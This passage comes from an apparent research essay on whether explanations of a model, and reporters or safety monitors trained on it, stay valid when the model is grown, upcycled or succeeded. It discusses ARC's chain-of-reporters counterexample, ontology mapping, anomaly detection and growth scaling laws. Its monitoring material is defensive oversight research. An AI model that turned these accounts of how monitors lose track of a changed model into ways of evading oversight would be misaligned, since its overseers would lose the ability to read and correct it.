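One reply is that a predictor with two modes might need to translate between them to make its own predictions. It could track most of the grid as gliders, for example, and convert a glider into cells when it needs to predict a collision in detail. A reporter could use this internal translator to turn the new mode's state into the old mode's, which it can already read. In the invented example, the figure for the honest update might then drop from 80 to 15, and the chain would hold.

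The Alignment Research Center doubts this would work in the cases it worries about, where direct translation is already more complex than either mode of prediction. An internal translator could then be inefficient, because the predictor might improve faster by using the same capacity for the new mode until it no longer needed the old one.

This answer is reasonable in a worst-case argument, which only requires that such a predictor be possible. It is much weaker as a forecast, because an old mode that contains years of useful training may be worth connecting to a new one, and nobody has measured how often real networks build such connections.

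### Goals and labels in an outgrown model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) explains how a similar problem can affect a system's goals. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model of the world. Suppose a programmer gives an agent the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer has a clear meaning. A safety monitor's labels could lose their meaning in the same way if they refer to concepts that the successor no longer uses.

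The solution proposed by de Blanc is to find a map φ that takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. If U gives the value of each old state, then the expected value of U after applying φ gives the value of each new state. A second map, written φ⁻¹ although it may not be an exact inverse, goes the other way. Both should allow each model to stand in for the other. For every action, it should be possible to translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of the action there, and translate the result back:

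φ⁻¹ T₀ φ ≈ T₁

Here T₀ and T₁ are matrices of the probabilities that the action leads from one state to another in the old and new models. The two models should also predict similar observations. No one has to label any states by hand, because the maps depend only on the structure of the two models.

In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five. The best maps found in ten runs matched the two ends correctly, so the goal survived. The new middle position corresponded about equally to the old second and third positions.

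That ambiguity is harmless for this goal but would matter for others. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old second position, the map would give the new second position a value of 1 and the new middle position a value of about 0.5, although the original goal covered only one position. In round trips between the models, the middle position returns to itself only 28% of the time, because four states can't represent five positions separately, although the paper describes these trips as nearly recovering the original information.

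The corridor is also an easy case, since the two models have almost the same structure. The paper describes its method as ad hoc, limited to models with a finite number of states, and impractical for large ones. The method would have much less to match if the successor's model were organised differently. Christiano and colleagues imagine a system that makes long-term social predictions from principles that don't involve individual people's beliefs or preferences. They worry most about even messier differences, where people might not recognise the system's concepts as concepts at all.

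### Finding a concept by what it explains

The Alignment Research Center later moved away from trying to make the reporter's training favour honesty. Its *Finding gliders in the game of life* instead proposes searching for a human concept inside a model by looking for what explains a pattern people have noticed.

Suppose scientists watch a Game of Life through two sensors, 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each detects a live cell at 0.1% of steps. If the detections were independent, the second sensor would fire exactly 100 steps after the first at 0.0001% of steps. This actually happens at 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. The scientists suspect that something travels between the sensors and call it a glider, without knowing what it consists of. They then train a model to predict the readings, and it happens to simulate individual cells. In this model, the best explanation of the pattern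 is that five particular cells sometimes appear together and nothing blocks their path. To decide whether a new pair of readings comes from a glider, the scientists check whether both parts of the explanation hold in that case.

This method could work across modes of prediction because the scientists identify a glider by its effects, not by its place in an earlier model. But it carries forward only the concept, which researchers have to find again in each new model. It also has difficulty with familiar things that arise in unfamiliar ways. The explanation includes how gliders normally form, so it might not cover gliders produced by a device in the grid. In that case, the scientists would have an anomaly detector instead of a glider detector. The Alignment Research Center suggests ways around this but doesn't know whether they would work. In experiments on language models, *Mechanistic Anomaly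 Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* found that detectors based on internal features worked well on only some tasks.

### How new mechanisms appear in real networks

Small transformers learn distinct methods of prediction during training. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer models on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. The models could use the frequencies of either single states or pairs of neighbouring states. They could also either memorise the training chains or estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, which works for new chains too. These two choices give four strategies, and the team traced a different circuit for each.

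Early in training, the models predicted from the frequencies of single states. When the training set contained many chains, they then switched abruptly to estimating which state tends to follow which. When it contained few, they shifted gradually from single states to pairs, and they memorised the chains. With an intermediate number, the models learned to generalise to new chains but later lost this ability as they memorised those in the training set.

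The abrupt switch also changed an existing component, the first attention layer. Before the switch, this layer averaged over the whole sequence, much as the bracket counter's first head does. Afterwards, it attended to the preceding state, which let the second layer find earlier occurrences of the current state and read what followed them. A description of the first layer that was accurate before the switch would have become wrong within a short period of training. This is worse for inheritance than the center's counterexample, in which the old mode remains intact for a while.

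There is also evidence of something like a mode that enters with low weight. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) studied a similar task and reproduced a model's predictions almost exactly as a weighted average of four algorithms. The averaging weights shifted during training, sometimes sharply. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) used a weighted average of a memorising and a generalising predictor on three kinds of task. The formula had three fitted parameters and did not use the model's own weights, but it closely predicted the model's outputs throughout training. These results concern outputs, though, and a single circuit could also produce predictions between those of two strategies. Park and colleagues call their evidence about the mechanisms preliminary.

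Larger language models show sudden changes too. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. Barez and colleagues describe how these heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The models became sharply better at using earlier context in the same period.

Some apparent jumps come from how researchers measure performance. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises smoothly from 0.8 to 0.9 to 0.99, the share of correct answers goes from 11% to 35% to 90%. This can't explain every case, since researchers also see sharp changes in continuous measures and internal representations. But even a real jump in performance can have gradual causes. In one controlled study that Barez and colleagues cite, many heads slowly developed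 induction-like behaviour, and their combined effect produced the sudden improvement. In grokking, a small network memorises its training examples, then much later and quite suddenly learns to handle new ones. The circuit responsible grows steadily during the long period when test performance hardly changes. Nobody has shown that the quantitative findings on grokking apply to large-scale pretraining.

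New abilities can also build on old ones. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) trained models on small algebra problems. Some abilities, including copying a known fact, appeared abruptly. Others, such as recognising an identity element and eliminating wrong answers, developed gradually and together, apparently by building on copying. In such a case, someone who already understood the copying mechanism might need to update their explanation only modestly to cover these other abilities.

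### What this means for the chain

The counterexample to the chain of reporters depends on how complex the honest update is, so how fast a mechanism appears doesn't settle whether the chain would work. The update can be very complex even if the new mode takes over slowly, while an induction head can form quickly and still be easy to explain in a sentence. The small transformers show that networks can change their method of prediction, but all four methods in the Markov task are simple enough for people to describe. None of these experiments found a mode that was harder to translate than a person's beliefs would be to simulate.

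Evidence about typical networks also can't refute a worst-case argument, which needs only one possible exception. But a developer who wants to know whether a chain would probably work for real models has no direct evidence either way. The Markov task would be a good way to get some. Researchers could train a reporter at each checkpoint to answer questions about the Markov chain that generated a sequence, using labels from an observer who sees only part of the sequence. They could then measure how large an update the reporter needs to stay accurate, especially across the abrupt switch, and compare it with what simulating the observer would require.

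Developers could also watch for a new mode while its weight is still low, and stop to interpret it before relying on the next reporter. That would be difficult with current methods. Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all the evidence for early warning signs is retrospective, since researchers usually analyse a finished mechanism and then look for traces of it in earlier checkpoints. To catch a mode that no earlier model had, developers would have to recognise the beginnings of a mechanism without knowing what it would become.

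## Can reused models keep up with models trained from scratch?

Most of the evidence comes from model growth and upcycling, which developers already use to save computation. Translation has no effect on the successor's performance, because developers can still train it however they like. Freezing usually cost some accuracy in the small models described earlier, but there is little evidence from larger models.

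### What reuse saves and costs

Training a model with N parameters on T tokens takes about 6NT operations, the standard estimate that Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) use in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. If a developer uses a half-size model for a fraction f of the tokens and then grows it, the total is

6(N/2)(fT) + 6N(1 − f)T = 6NT(1 − f/2)

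Training a model at half size for half of its tokens saves a quarter of the computation, provided the grown model ends up as good as one that was full size throughout. If the small model already exists for other reasons, the developer also saves all the computation needed to train it.

In return, the developer accepts the old design. The successor usually inherits the vocabulary and, when only its depth grows, the width of the residual stream. The old design can also limit how a model grows. InfiX AI decided against copying layers in place for its model InfiX-V1 because this would have broken a repeating pattern of two kinds of attention layer. The team stacked the layers instead. The loss jumped, and the team had to raise the learning rate gradually again over 100 steps, but the loss fell below its old level before those steps ended (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *InfiX-V1*).

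### Growth in very large models

InfiX-V1 is one of two recent models with more than 200 billion parameters that their developers describe growing during training on trillions of tokens. The Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes the other, LongCat-Flash, from the Chinese technology company Meituan. The table also includes the model that Shravan grew to about 120 billion parameters and the largest model from Wang and colleagues, who compared stacking with in-place copying. All four are mixtures of experts.

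| Model | How it grew | Final parameters | Comparison with a model of that size trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash | 14 layers stacked to 28 | 560 billion | None |
| InfiX-V1 | More layers and experts, in four steps | 209 billion | None |
| Shravan's model | 1.78 billion parameters to 5, 9 and then 120 billion | 119 billion | None |
| Wang and colleagues' model | 17 billion parameters to 35 and then 70 billion | 70 billion | 6.2 points more accurate for equal additional computation |

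InfiX-V1, a grown model, competes with the best open models of its size. It trained on 13.4 trillion tokens, and its base version averages 80.6 on 23 benchmarks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has more parameters in total but slightly fewer active on each token, averages 79.3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averages 80.9 with over seven times as many parameters as InfiX-V1. The InfiX team calculates that its model gained about eight times as much ability per unit of computation as the next best model. But the compared models differed in training data and design, so growth may account for only a small part of that advantage. The team also changed the data at each growth step, adding harder mathematics and code when it added layers, so researchers have another reason to recheck any inherited explanation.

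LongCat-Flash provides weaker evidence for reuse. Its 14-layer source trained on tens of billions of the run's roughly 20 trillion tokens, or at most about 0.5%. By the formula above, using a half-size model for those tokens saved at most about 0.25% of the computation. The team grew the model because it expected a better result. In a test model with 6 billion active parameters, the loss rose just after growth, then fell faster than in a randomly initialised model and ended lower. The report plots this but gives no figure for the gain. The team also warns that training the small model for too long may make the large one learn less from each token.

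Growing a model can require little hardware. Shravan ran every stage on a single machine with eight GPUs. At the largest size, Shravan stored the experts' weights in compressed form and trained low-rank corrections to them, which have 2.26 billion parameters instead of more than 100 billion. Compression rounds the weights, so even before the corrections are trained, an old explanation of an expert would apply to an approximation of that expert. Shravan also tried periodically merging the corrections into the stored weights. This had worked in models with under a billion parameters, but at 120 billion it made training diverge, so Shravan abandoned it. The final model has a training loss of 1.78, but Shravan reports no benchmark scores, so it is hard to tell how good the model is.

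### Whether the source counts as free

Wang and colleagues' gain of 6.2 points comes from the only direct comparison in the table, and it depends on leaving out the computation used to train the source model. They trained that 17-billion-parameter model on about 600 billion tokens, about 13 times the compute-optimal amount. They then doubled its layers, trained it on 300 billion more tokens, doubled its experts and trained it on another 100 billion. The model trained from scratch received only as much computation as the grown one used after the first 600 billion tokens. This is the right comparison for a developer who already has a trained model and wants a larger one, but it doesn't show that a developer without one should train a small model first.

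In a smaller experiment, the team doubled the layers of a 3-billion-parameter model at different points in its training. When every grown model received the same additional computation, the result was nearly always better if the original model had been better trained. Final accuracy was 38.8% for a model trained from scratch, and 42.1%, 47.2% and 49.0% for models grown after 8,000, 48,000 and 88,000 training steps.

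When the total computation was fixed instead, a longer-trained source left less for the larger model. Most of the grown models were still about as accurate as the one trained from scratch or slightly better, but those grown very late did worse. Wang and colleagues recommend spending at least roughly as much computation after growth as before it. Growth therefore seems to sacrifice little accuracy even when the computation used to train the source is counted, at least in runs of this length.

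### Diminishing returns from a well-trained source

Longer runs are less favourable to reuse. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters in two stages, in over 450 runs. In the first stage, a source model trained on D₁ tokens. In the second, the team either grew the model or switched it to new data, and trained it on D₂ more. The final loss closely followed

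L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

where A, E and the three α's are positive constants that the team fitted to the results. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. The factor D₁^(−α₁) is the head start, which improves as the source trains for longer. The second exponent shows how quickly further training helps. As D₁ rises, this exponent moves closer to zero, so each additional token lowers the loss by less.

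The constants in this example are invented, with A = 1, α₁ = 0.04, α₂ = 0.2 and α₃ = 0.02. Tokens are counted in billions, and logarithms are base 10. For a source trained on 10 billion tokens, log D₁ is 1 and the second exponent is −0.18. For a source trained on 1,000 billion, log D₁ is 3 and the second exponent is −0.14. The example also assumes that a model of the larger size trained from scratch follows 1.26 × D₂^(−0.24). The table gives the loss above E.

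| Tokens in the second stage | Source trained on 10 billion | Source trained on 1,000 billion | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 100 billion | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 billion | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

With a short second stage, the heavily trained source is the best start and training from scratch is the worst. With a long one, the order is reversed. The two grown models are level at exactly 100 billion tokens, and it is easy to see why. D₂^(α₃ log D₁) equals D₁^(α₃ log D₂), so the law can be rewritten with everything that depends on the source in one factor:

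D₁^(−α₁ + α₃ log D₂)

This exponent is zero when log D₂ = α₁/α₃, which here is 2. At that point, the length of the source's training makes no difference. When log D₂ is larger, a longer-trained source gives a worse result.

The law also reconciles Liew and Kato's results with those of Wang and colleagues, who found that training the source more helped. Wang and colleagues' fixed additional budget may have been too small to reach the crossing.

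The evidence supports some parts of the law better than others. The term that links the two stages clearly improves the fit. When Liew and Kato doubled a model's layers, the typical error in predicting the loss of a run left out of the fit was 0.0028 with this term and 0.0078 without it. When they grew a model from 0.5 billion to 1 billion parameters, training from scratch eventually did better, even though the comparison left out the compute used to train the source. But they could not confirm that a longer-trained source eventually gives a worse result than a shorter-trained one. They trained a very small grown model on up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, and random variation between runs hid any difference. They did not see the longer-trained source fall behind in the larger model either.

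Upcycling follows a law of the same form. Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, also estimate how many tokens an upcycled model can train on before training from scratch becomes more efficient. For a dense source with N₁ billion parameters, the threshold is about

4 × N₁^(−0.7 + 0.04 log N₁) billion tokens

This gives about 6.6 billion tokens for a 0.5-billion-parameter source and 4 billion for a 1-billion-parameter source. Large models now train on trillions of tokens, so if the formula held at their scale, upcycling would help only with short extra runs. But the formula comes from dense models of up to a billion parameters and one mixture design, and several companies have upcycled much larger models.

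Liew and colleagues suggest that the slowdown occurs because the experts all start as copies of a layer that is already close to its best, so they struggle to become different from one another. If so, the closeness to the source that helps researchers reuse an old explanation also slows the successor's improvement. Liew and Kato found that heavily trained sources had larger gradients in the second stage, which may make them harder to optimise. Neither explanation has much direct evidence yet.

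### Growth planned from the start

A developer who plans to grow a model can stop training the small one while it is still a good start. Chen and colleagues studied this case. They set aside the idea of saving old models and treated growth as a way to add depth when it is most useful. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so a deep network may waste computation early in training. The team asked whether growth changes how quickly loss falls as the computation budget C increases, using the form

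L(C) = E + A(C/C₀)^(−γ)

where C₀ is a fixed reference budget. A smaller A saves the same fraction of computation at every scale, while a larger exponent γ saves a fraction that increases with scale. Most improvements to a model's design change only A.

The grown models start with two copies of a central block of layers and switch to four partway through training. They also include an operator that normalises the residual stream between blocks and adds back an early representation of the input. The table shows how many times more computation an ordinary transformer needs to reach the same loss.

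| Version | At 10¹⁸ operations | At 10²⁰ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and extra block, no growth | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| The same, with growth | 1.30 | 1.55 |
| Contribution of growth (second row divided by first) | 1.09 | 1.16 |

Growth alone accounts for a fairly small part of the total, but its contribution increases with scale. The team then trained a model that grew from 5 billion to 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times the largest compute budget in the fit. Its loss was slightly lower than the law predicted. According to the same fit, the full design's advantage over an ordinary transformer is 1.8 at that budget and would reach 2.7 at 10²⁵ operations, though the second figure is extrapolated by a factor of about 8,000.

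The InfiX team found a constant saving instead. Its fits were 2.426 × C^(−0.0597) for training from scratch and 2.394 × C^(−0.0597) for models that gained layers partway through. Setting the two losses equal gives a ratio of computation of

(2.394 / 2.426)^(1/0.0597) ≈ 0.80

which is a saving of about 20%. But *InfiX-V1* gives both curves the same exponent by assumption, so this fit could not have revealed a saving that increases with scale. The largest model in it had 3 billion parameters, with 430 million active on each token.

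These results are compatible with Liew and Kato's. Chen and colleagues choose the best model size and number of tokens for each compute budget, and their grown models train on only seven or eight tokens per parameter. Liew and Kato keep the model's size fixed and train it for far longer, to a total of at least about 200 tokens per parameter. Growing a model can therefore be a good way to reach a given loss with little compute, but a poor start for a model that will train for a very long time, as most widely used models do.

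The model that is most efficient to expand may contain very little to explain. *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (2025) reports a consistently better exponent when models start with one transformer layer or none. A model with no layers has no attention heads or feed-forward neurons, so it has no circuits to carry forward.

### Exact preservation and the choice of a start

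A developer who wanted to keep old explanations valid would naturally choose function-preserving growth, but it has no consistent performance advantage. LongCat-Flash and InfiX-V1 both grew by stacking, which changes the model's outputs immediately.

Among methods that preserve the outputs, a short trial run doesn't reliably show which will train best. In Unlu's comparison of cloning with the dormant-half method, a developer who picked the winner after 16 steps would have chosen the worse method for 128 steps in three of six cases. The differences were small, between about 0.001 and 0.03 in average loss. In models this small, a researcher could therefore ask for the dormant-half method, which is easier to interpret, without the developer giving up much.

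### OpenAI Five and its rerun

The best-known case of reusing trained weights through a long series of changes is OpenAI Five, a reinforcement learning system that played the video game Dota 2 and beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. OpenAI had trained it over ten months, during which the team kept changing the game's rules, the information the network received and the network itself. About twenty times, the team transferred the trained weights into a new design instead of starting again, a process it called surgery. It used methods related to Net2Net so that the system played about as well immediately after each transfer as before.

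The team then trained a second system, called Rerun, from scratch with the final design. OpenAI's 2019 report gives this comparison.

| System | Training time | Computation (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, with surgery | 10 months | about 770 |
| Rerun, from scratch | 2 months | about 150 |

Rerun used about a fifth as much computation as OpenAI Five and won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five's final version. It was still improving when the team stopped training it, whereas OpenAI Five had levelled off at a lower standard.

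Surgery was still useful. Twenty restarts of two months each would have taken 40 months, and the team would not have had a strong system to test in the meantime. Rerun also benefited from everything the team had learned about rules, rewards and settings, so surgery doesn't account for the whole difference in how much training the two needed. But Rerun's better final performance suggests that a network can keep limitations from its earlier designs. A developer who carries components through many generations of language models might face the same problem and eventually prefer to start again, which would end the line of inheritance.

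### Settled parts and useful starting points

These results suggest a conflict between explaining a model and reusing it. Researchers would prefer to study a small model once its parts have settled. In the pretraining studies described earlier, many features kept changing direction until late in training, and neuron turnover slowed while the developers lowered the learning rate. But for a successor that will train for a long time, Liew and Kato's law favours a source that stopped early. Wang and colleagues also recommend growing a model from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate falls, unless the developer carefully retunes it. Researchers could therefore explain the finished small model while developers grow an earlier version of it, in which some parts work differently.

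This is an inference from separate experiments and needs testing, because none of the growth studies measured whether explanations survived and none of the pretraining studies grew the model afterwards. The conflict may not matter for simple components that form early. Some components may also never settle, so researchers would gain little by waiting for them. If the successor trains only briefly, the most heavily trained source may be the best choice for everyone.

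A direct test would start with one small model saved at many points in its training. Researchers would explain the same components in each saved copy, grow every copy in the same way, and train the successors for equally long. They would compare the successors' losses and measure how well the old explanations still predicted what each component did. The training would have to continue past the point where a model trained from scratch overtakes the successors, because the law predicts that a heavily trained source does the most harm there.
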